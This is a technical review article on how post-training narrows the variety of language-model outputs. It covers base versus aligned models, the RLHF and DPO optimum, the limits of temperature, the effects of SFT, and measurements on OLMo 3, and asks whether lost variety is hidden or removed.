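# What post-training hides and what it removes in open-ended generation

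## Base models, aligned models, and the difference between hidden and removed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It turns the base model into an aligned model, an assistant that follows instructions and the kind of model most people use.

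Post-training makes a model's answers much more useful but less varied. When given the same open-ended prompt many times, an aligned model tends to repeat itself where its base model does not. Researchers call this diversity collapse, or mode collapse, and they disagree about what has happened to the missing answers. The answers may still be in the aligned model, where a small intervention could bring them back, or training may have removed them.

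West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models from Meta's Llama-3.1 family for a random integer between 0 and 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers each from the base model and four aligned versions of it. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a mild lean towards 7. All the aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time.

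Repetition in an aligned model is not by itself evidence of loss, since the base model might have been repetitive too. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four aligned models for a story, 20,000 times in all. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%. They also searched the open training data of one of the models, OLMo 3, and found that the recurring words were rare in its pretraining documents and appeared in only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data. Post-training is therefore the likely source of the repetition, but they ran no base models, so we don't know what the base model would have written.

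### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z′ / T) over all tokens)

A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the network scores the vocabulary again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The user can set the temperature, T. At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely token. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together.

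Researchers can compute the probabilities of short answers instead of estimating them from samples. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for requests for a random integer, using 15 pairs of base and aligned models. The paper measured total variation distance from an even spread, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. For a number between 1 and 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b scored 0.135. The aligned version scored 0.966, about the highest score possible, and when its reply was already begun as "Answer: ", it gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimals. The aligned model was less even than the base model in all 15 pairs. Little of this unevenness came from the sampling program, since a common setting that discards unlikely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

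Raising the temperature may not restore variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities and measured the score it gave each option. On some tasks, the top option led the next by more than 14. At T = 1, a lead of 14 means odds of exp(14), or about 1.2 million to one. Getting a 70/30 split from that lead would require a temperature near 17, but the public interface allows at most 2. Temperature also affects every token at once. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found good and bad continuations mixed far down the ranking, so raising the temperature makes both more likely.

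### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the network to make those answers more probable, by minimising the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the collection. This trains the model to imitate the answers, so what it learns depends on who or what wrote them.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement about which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

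Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgements of quality with checks a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

OLMo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI released the model after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the recipe for the "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, DPO used about 200,000 pairs, and RLVR used about 105,000 prompts. A parallel "RL-Zero" series skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can use releases like these to study how much variety was lost and at which stage.

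### Why "is it still there?" needs a budget

The exponential function is never zero, so the softmax gives every token some probability at every step, and every possible text therefore has some probability. (Sampling programs may cut unlikely tokens to zero, but the user can switch that off.) The set of texts with non-zero probability is called the support of the distribution, and it is the same for any two models that share a vocabulary. Defining "removed" as "given zero probability" is therefore not useful, because post-training never removes texts from the support or adds them to it.

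The number of answers needed to see a behaviour is what matters in practice. If a behaviour has probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p answers. Ansari found that base models return the endpoints of a range between 0.30 and 0.60 times as often as an average number inside it, while aligned models typically return them at most 0.001 times as often. For a random number from 1 to 100, a 95% chance of seeing "1" therefore takes roughly 500 to 1,000 answers from a base model and typically at least 300,000 from an aligned one. Both models can produce "1", but a sample of a thousand answers will probably include it only if they come from the base model.

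In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) build this dependence on resources into their concept of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. These budgets limit sampling, search, further training, and how far that training may move the model from its starting point. Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regions by how hard they are to reach.

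- **Basins** hold the behaviours that a model produces reliably under ordinary sampling.
- **Tails** hold behaviours that are rare in a single answer but turn up when one draws many.
- Behind **barriers** lie behaviours that depend on a run of unlikely intermediate steps, such as a long argument that the model must sustain before it pays off. Drawing more samples does not reliably get there, and search or outside tools may.
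- The **unsupported** region lies beyond all of these, and reaching it takes new information or a different model.

Li and Liu define the last region as behaviours to which the base model assigns a probability of exactly zero, though they note that a softmax does not assign zero probabilities. The region makes more sense as a limit, containing behaviours too improbable to sample within any realistic computing budget. Li and Liu also describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single agreed measure, and say that the regions shift with the model, the sampling method, the means of recognising success and the computing budget. A claim that a behaviour is or is not accessible is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the budget.

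Li and Liu use the concept to ask what training adds. They call post-training capability elicitation if it only makes behaviour already in the base model's accessible support more reliable, and capability creation if it brings new behaviour into reach. Using the concept to ask what training takes away extends their argument. The aligned model becomes the starting point, the base model's behaviours become the targets, and the question is which region each behaviour has moved to. A behaviour that sat in a basin of the base model may now lie in a tail of the aligned model, behind a barrier, or out of reach.

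Some of what looks like collapse is alternatives becoming rare rather than disappearing. An influential paper on the homogeneity of language models had reported that requests for a metaphor about time produce only two clusters of answers, a river and a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 new answers from 15 models. They found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by a long list of less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. They argue that a different prompt could make these alternatives more common, since they already appear under the plain prompt. However, the list pools answers from all 15 models, and much of its variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. They did not test whether any single model can produce the full range.

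Bringing back a missing answer is much easier than bringing back the spread of answers. An aligned model still gives "1" immediately when asked for the smallest positive integer, so it has not lost that answer, but it lacks the base model's habit of spreading its choices when nothing favours one over another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer up to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, its answers clustered on another number instead, with 37 in 52% of calls.

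### Hidden and removed as a matter of cost

A behaviour is hidden if the aligned model rarely shows it but a small, specified intervention restores it, and removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. These are the two ends of a scale given by the ratio c/c₀, where c is the least effort anyone has needed to restore the behaviour in the aligned model and c₀ is the effort needed to teach it from scratch to a comparable model. A ratio close to 0 means hidden and a ratio close to 1 means removed. Most real cases probably fall in between, and for these, reporting the effort is more informative than choosing a label. The effort may be a reworded prompt, a thousand extra samples, an edit to the network's internal activations or some hours of further training, so the ratio is meaningful only if c and c₀ are measured in the same unit.

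It is easier to show that a behaviour was hidden than that it was removed, because one simple intervention that brings it back is enough. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. That alone proves little, because the task states the proportions. Their survey experiment is better evidence. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion polls in the role of one respondent after another, and the pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. A single request to write out how the public would answer cut the distance to 0.22. The model therefore already had some knowledge of how opinions vary that the role-playing did not bring out. It is not known how much more the base version of GPT-4o would have shown.

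A failed attempt to recover variety is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the OLMo 3 Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether that format was limiting variety. Accuracy fell on hard tasks and variety did not recover. They conclude that the collapse is in the network's weights and that inference-time methods alone cannot address it. The experiment supports the first claim well, at least against the rival explanation that the format was responsible. One intervention cannot establish the second, because a change in the weights can suppress a behaviour that is still easy to bring out by another method. Further attempts can overturn a verdict of "removed" but not one of "hidden", because the least effort known to bring out a behaviour can only fall as people try more methods.

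### The recovery fraction

Interventions seldom succeed or fail completely, so it helps to say how much of the lost variety came back:

recovery fraction = (elicited − aligned) / (base − aligned)

All three terms are scores on the same measure of diversity, taken at the same stated quality. "Elicited" is the aligned model's score with the intervention in place. Take an invented example, in which the base model scores 0.32, the aligned model 0.12 and the aligned model under some intervention 0.22. The fraction is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. (The first two figures happen to match the averages that Karouzos and colleagues report for OLMo 3 Base and Think, on a measure of how far apart answers lie in meaning. The 0.22 is made up.)

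The condition about quality matters because an intervention that merely made the aligned model incoherent could raise its variety to the base level and register as full recovery. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 groups of distinct meaning on average and the aligned model's into 2.58, but a reward model scored the base answers at 1.28 for quality and the aligned ones at 7.62. The condition should apply to the base model too, since part of its variety consists of bad answers that are not worth recovering. One way to apply it is to set a minimum quality and count only the answers from all three sources that meet it.

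The recovery fraction also depends on the scale used to measure diversity. Suppose, in another invented example, that entropy is 3 bits for the base model, 1 for the aligned model and 2 after an intervention. The recovery is 50%. Converted into effective numbers of distinct answers, the same scores are 8, 2 and 4, and the recovery is 33%. Both figures are valid, but fractions from different measures are not comparable.

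In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) scored the variety of stories from models with 2.5 billion parameters. A base model scored 8.56, the same model after ordinary SFT scored 6.88, and a model trained with their new method scored 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap. Their method adds short content tags to the pretraining documents and keeps post-training from altering how the model predicts those tags. It prevents much of the loss in a model that was pretrained differently. They did not recover variety from the model that had lost it, so the 85% figure does not show whether that model's variety was hidden or removed.

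### Two directions of test

Experiments on this subject try either to make a base model act like an aligned one or to make an aligned model act like its base model, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports an experiment in which a large base model wrote text and a small aligned model supplied a single word wherever the base model's next word was uncertain. Most of these insertions came near the beginning, and a few assistant-style words were enough to push the base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of aligned models. The base model was thus already capable of this narrowness. The number experiments partly support this. West and Potts found that 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so alignment strengthened an existing bias. However, Ansari found that aligned models avoid round numbers and base models do not, which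 suggests that post-training can also create a new tendency.

Results like these show where aligned behaviour came from, but not whether base behaviour survived in the aligned model. Suppose two aligned models both answer 7 to every request for a number. One still has the old spread of answers behind a preference for 7, while in the other, training has removed whatever produced the spread. Finding a prompt that makes the base model answer 7 every time can't distinguish these cases, because the experiment doesn't involve either aligned model. Only an intervention on the aligned model can distinguish them. Similarly, a system that lets the base model write some of the words, like the one built by Wang and colleagues, can produce varied answers without showing that the aligned model kept any variety of its own.

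In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) do start from the altered model. They trained models towards one side of a difference in cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, and measured default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt asks for no particular viewpoint, and steerability, which is its ability to take up a viewpoint when told to. A model can have a narrow default and still be fully steerable, in which case the other views are hidden and an instruction is enough to reach them. The default narrowed first, and with more training steerability declined as well. In most of the failures, the model also could not tell which answer expressed the requested view, and few failures looked like refusal. Yet when the researchers trained the models briefly on that recognition task alone, much of the lost steerability returned while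 the default changed little. If this training uncovered an old ability rather than teaching a new one, the lost behaviour was nearer the hidden end than the failures under instruction had suggested. Establishing that requires a control model that never had the ability.

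## What the training objectives predict

The objective behind RLHF and DPO has an exact solution, which shows how much variety a perfectly trained model would lose and what someone would need to know to recover it by calculation.

### The optimum of reward training

Take a single prompt. Let base(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training searches for the distribution p over answers that maximises

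average of r(y) − (1/β) × average of log(p(y) / base(y))

with both averages taken over answers sampled from p. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from the base distribution. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so it acts as a penalty for moving away from the base model. A larger β shrinks the penalty and so means a weaker tie to the base model. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is 1/β here.)

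The two averages combine into one:

−(1/β) × average of log(p(y) / (base(y)·exp(β·r(y))))

The products base(y)·exp(β·r(y)) do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p*. The objective then equals (log Z − KL divergence of p from p*) / β. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore

aligned(y) ∝ base(y)·exp(β·r(y))

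where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". Each answer keeps its base probability as a factor, and training multiplies it by a second factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

"Base" in this formula means the penalty's reference model. This is usually the SFT model, so undoing the reward factor would recover that model, not the pretrained one.

### A worked example

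Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with the base probabilities and rewards below, and β = 10. The last two columns show the effect of sampling the aligned model at a higher temperature.

| Answer | Base | Reward | Aligned | Aligned, T = 2 | Aligned, T = 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.725 | 0.399 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.231 | 0.302 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.199 |
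| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0024 | 0.100 |

Answer D falls from 1 in 10 samples to about 1 in 97,000. The effective number of answers, which is the exponential of the entropy, falls from 3.6 to 1.4.

In theory, this loss is reversible. Multiplying each aligned probability by exp(−β·r(y)) and rescaling gives exactly the base distribution. But this requires knowing r accurately. At β = 10, an error of 0.1 in one answer's reward makes its restored weight wrong by a factor of 2.7, and at β = 100 by a factor of 22,000. Anyone who has the base model can work out the rewards by comparing the two models' probabilities, but they don't need to reconstruct the base distribution because they already have it.

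Reweighting also works only on answers that appear in the samples. A 95% chance of seeing D at least once requires about 290,000 samples, so D lies outside the model's accessible support for most sampling budgets. The whole calculation assumes that the trained network has reached the optimum.

### Why temperature is a poor substitute

Most users have no access to the rewards, but they can raise the temperature. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so the optimum becomes proportional to base(y)^(1/T)·exp(β·r(y)/T). The reward factor weakens, but the base distribution also flattens. At T = 2, the probability of D is still only 0.24%. At very high temperatures, all four answers approach 25%, which gives the uniform distribution rather than the base distribution.

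At one point in between, T = 8.2, the example does return almost exactly to the base distribution, because its rewards rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the base probabilities. Training therefore only exaggerated preferences the base model already had. If the rewards for A to D are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.8 instead, B falls from 30% to about 1 in 30,000 and D ends up at 3.3%. Sampling at T = 8.2 now gives 41%, 12%, 20% and 27%. B, the base model's second choice, is now the least likely answer at every temperature, because temperature never changes a ranking, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Changing the temperature can therefore undo training that exaggerates the base model's preferences, but it can't restore their order once training has changed it.

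Even in the favourable case, the temperature has to act on whole answers. Sampling programs apply it to one token at a time, which is equivalent only when the answer is a single token. For longer texts, Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that a higher temperature means more diversity. In an invented counterexample, a model begins with word X 90% of the time, followed by any of 100 equally likely words, and with word Y 10% of the time, followed by one fixed word. The effective number of texts is about 87. At T = 2 the model begins with Y 25% of the time, and the number drops to about 55 because more of the samples begin with Y, which has only one continuation.

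Raising per-token temperature also damages the text. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The doctor often had the same name. At T = 1.4 the stories varied more, but many contained strings that were not words. Their alternative changes the training objective to have the effect of a temperature on whole answers. This raised diversity with much less damage, but it doesn't recover anything from a model that has already collapsed.

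### Why the optimum is so concentrated

The worked example used a mild setting. Slocum and colleagues report that RLHF and DPO typically use penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to β between 10 and 100. They also show that these settings amplify the majority's preference when judges disagree. The standard reward model sets the difference in reward between two answers to the log odds that a judge prefers one over the other. If 80% of judges prefer the first answer, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 10, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. An optimal model that started with no preference between the two would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

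GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that collapse of this kind is what correct optimisation should produce. Their analysis compares two answers, for which Z cancels out:

log(aligned(y₁) / aligned(y₂)) = log(base(y₁) / base(y₂)) + β·(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

If two answers are equally likely under the base model, their predicted relative probability after training depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000), reportedly a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

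When one answer has the higher reward and the other has the higher base probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one of their examples, the more common answer is about 6.7 times as likely under the base model and has a reward of 0.75, while the rarer one has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at a β of about 7.6. At β = 100, the higher-reward answer is about ten billion times as likely as the other. The model regularly produces both answers only if β is small.

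If the two rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers in most RLVR, the second term is zero and the two answers keep their base ratio, whatever the value of β. At the optimum, training therefore makes a rare correct answer neither more nor less likely relative to a common one.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that real training goes further than this. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model equally for answering "1" or "2". Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the base model preferred, but some settled on "2". Under the formula, the base ratio should survive, so it cannot explain the runs that ended with only "2". Those networks were not at the optimum, and dividing out the reward would not have restored their base distribution.

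*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation. When rewards are only right or wrong, weakening the tie to the base model moves the ideal target towards the base distribution restricted to correct answers, which preserves their variety. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. Suppose a base model is right half the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over 500 possibilities, and training can reach two networks. One keeps that spread but is wrong 1% of the time, and the other always gives the same correct answer. At β = 100, the varied network scores higher on the objective (0.984 against 0.931). At β = 1,000, where the tie is weaker, the repetitive network scores higher (0.993 against 0.989) because the penalty for its lack of variety is now smaller than the reward for avoiding the last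 1% of errors.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, rather than to the usual explanations of poor exploration or weak regularisation. Without any penalty, every distribution over equally rewarded answers has the same average reward, so the objective does not favour keeping the original spread.

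GX-Chen and colleagues also show that changing the rewards can change the optimum. Their method raises the reward for good answers that have low probability under the base model, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. In the "1" or "2" task, many runs with this method produced both answers about equally often. Reinforcement learning therefore does not require the concentration, which results from how developers set the rewards and the penalty.

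### Annotators' preference for familiar text

A reward function could in principle be indifferent among good answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for the prompting method in its title, argue that rewards learned from people are not. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, the learned reward contains a bonus for text that a base model finds probable:

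r(y) = true quality + α·log base(y)

Among answers of equal true quality, the optimum then becomes

aligned(y) ∝ base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α·β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the base distribution as a low temperature would. The worked example above is almost exactly this case, with α about 0.72 and γ about 8.2, which is why T = 8.2 reversed the sharpening. If typicality bias were the only cause of collapse, the tuned model would rank answers in the same order as the base model, and applying a temperature to whole answers could recover the base distribution.

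To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and an increase of one standard deviation in the probability gap raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. Even with equal correctness ratings, however, the more probable answers may have been clearer or better organised, which would have given annotators good reason to prefer them.

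The size of the effect on a trained model is harder to judge, because the test used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Inserting α = 0.57 directly at β = 20 gives γ = 12.4, an extreme sharpening. If the bonus depends on the per-token average, dividing α by 100 for answers of 100 tokens gives a γ of only 1.11. The data support a preference for typical text much better than they support the claim that this preference accounts for most of the collapse.

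The timing of the change points to other causes as well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) collected short stories from every training stage of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how predictable each story was to the other family's base model. Stories from the trained stages were less surprising per token than those from the base models, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Almost all of the drop came at SFT, which does not train on comparisons between answers, so a bias in such comparisons cannot be the direct cause. DPO had some effect, since the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones to each family's own fully trained model.

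Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge pairs of stories. Training increased their preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, although with only ten prompts, the data are consistent with an increase of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. Because the judges were models, this is weak evidence about human annotators, but it shows that a model's writing can become much more predictable without a matching change in its judgements.

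### Supervised fine-tuning has a different target

SFT minimises the average of −log p(answer), which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the data from the model, so the optimal model reproduces the distribution of the data. If the training data for the four-answer prompt contain only A, the optimal model always answers A, whatever the base model did. If they contain all four answers equally often, the optimal model gives each answer equally often, which is more varied than the base model. In both cases, the aligned probabilities contain no information about the original ones, and there is no reward factor to divide out to recover them.

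SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human survey answers and human-written programs. The variety of the models' outputs moved towards that of the human data, whether it had started higher or lower. They also prove a limit on how far a well-fitted model's variety can differ from that of its training data. The same reasoning predicts that a model trained on text from one or two other models, as the OLMo 3 Think models were, will take on the variety of those models' answers.

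This suggests that SFT is the stage most likely to remove variety, while reward training is more likely to hide it. Experiments on forgetting fit that view, though they measure the loss of earlier abilities rather than of variety. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well by SFT or by reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained models kept more of their earlier abilities, and forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. Many distributions can solve a given task, and RL on a model's own samples tends to find one close to the base model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

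*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under SFT than under reinforcement learning. This contradicts a common intuition that reinforcement learning should abandon old behaviour faster, which is based on the direction in which each method measures KL divergence. However, both papers are about abilities on other tasks, and a model can keep those while its answers to a single prompt collapse to one.

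### One network, many prompts

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can produce any distribution of answers for any prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes an answer less likely on one prompt can change the model's behaviour on others.

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural difference, using only multiple-choice questions and leaving out two topics, work and family. The models' default answers shifted about as strongly on the omitted topics as on the others, and instructions to take the opposite view became less effective there too. The shift also appeared when the models answered in their own words. The formula, applied prompt by prompt, predicts no effect on questions outside the training set. With RLHF and DPO, a larger β caused a greater loss of steerability after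 the same number of training steps.

Theory therefore cannot show whether training that cuts the probability of answer D to 1 in 97,000 also damages whatever the network uses to produce D, along with other answers that depend on it. The probabilities for this prompt would be the same either way, as with the two models that always answer 7.

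## Direct comparisons of base and aligned outputs

The most direct way to study diversity collapse is to give a base model and its aligned version the same prompts, draw several answers from each, and compare how much the answers vary. The result depends on what the researchers count as variety, and also on sampling temperature and the length and quality of the answers, because base and aligned models usually differ in more than variety.

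### How researchers measure variety

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures that cover most of what this literature reports.

The simplest measure pools all the answers to a prompt, counts the distinct sequences of one to five words, and divides that count by the number expected if words were drawn at random from the vocabulary. It captures only differences in wording, not in meaning.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. The score is 0 if all the answers have the same vector and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

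The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. If λ stands for the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines, divided by the number of answers, the score is

exp(−sum of λ·log λ)

Suppose 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers. Of the 120 pairs, 64 differ, so the average embedding distance is 0.53, and the Vendi score is 2. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, the distance drops to 0.125 and the Vendi score to 1.26. Both measures mostly reflect the common answers, so a rare alternative adds little to either.

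A classifier measures logical diversity by estimating the probability that one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is 1 minus the average of (probability of implication − probability of contradiction). It is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. The classifier compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, then the second with the second, and so on. This works better for short factual answers than for stories, because the classifier may treat two unrelated plots as contradictions.

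A model can score high without being less predictable. West and Potts asked models for sequences of ten random integers between 0 and 10. Some of the large aligned models used the integers more evenly than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeats. Random sequences of this length most often contain three repeats, and so did the base model's. The aligned models' sequences most often contained none, which makes each number easier to guess from the ones before it.

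### Length, temperature and quality

Aligned models tend to write longer answers, and length affects most of these measures. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the share of distinct sequences. A single vector for a long text can also blur the differences between its parts.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. On story writing, the uncertainty at each token fell sharply in all three. For Gemma-3-12B, the effective number of choices per token dropped from 8.7 to 2.2. But the total uncertainty over a whole answer rose by 29% for Gemma, whose tuned version wrote longer answers. It hardly changed for Qwen3-8B and fell by 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. A fall in uncertainty per token therefore does not establish that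 the range of complete texts has shrunk.

However, Cheng and colleagues still found a collapse in a regression that controlled for length. At an average level of uncertainty per token, tuned models gave answers that varied less in meaning than those of base models. Variety in meaning rose about three times as steeply with uncertainty in the tuned models, so the gap was smaller where uncertainty was higher.

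Karouzos and colleagues checked for a length effect by comparing tasks, and found that answers were not consistently less varied on tasks with long answers. But this comparison does not address the concern about models that write answers of different lengths on the same task.

Every model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.368, compared with 0.323 in the main comparison, so it had somewhat more variety to lose in post-training than the main comparison suggests.

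Quality is the hardest difference to control for, because some of a base model's variety comes from bad answers. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that base models often treated a request for a story as a short passage to continue.

### Where OLMo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, fiction and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

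| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and ended up with similar amounts of variety, but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. Two models generated the answers in Think's SFT data, while the answers in Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This fits the theory that SFT moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its training data.

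Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, though, so its 38% loss does not measure what its data would do to a base model. Variety in that model had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on about 2.2 million more examples raised it to 62%. That training may have restored lost variety or taught the model new variety from the people and models that wrote the examples, and the embedding distances are compatible with both.

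The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but most stayed close to the base model in ability. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. When a language model judged the stories, theirs beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while Think's won 97%. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning alone could produce an assistant as good as Think and still preserve this much variety.

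In the two full assistants, meaning converged much more than wording did. On fiction, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models use varied wording to express the same content. But part of the rise may come from the base model repeating itself within single answers, which also lowers its score because the count pools all 16 answers. Logical diversity on fiction hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.12, but for the reason given above this is weak evidence that the plots remained different.

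### Lost errors and lost correct answers

If a model stops making mistakes, its answers vary less. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all the answers and over the correct ones only. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

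| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Competition geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
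| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss remains after the errors are removed. The paper's main text gives somewhat lower figures for the remaining share on mathematics and IFEval, and only 38% on MBPP. The MBPP figure seems to be reversed, since 38% is the share that disappears with the errors.

HumanEval is the exception, but its result is fragile. The calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and according to the paper's main accuracy figures, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model's score for correct answers is therefore based on at most 23 problems, probably easy ones with few sensible solutions, while Instruct's score covers nearly the whole set.

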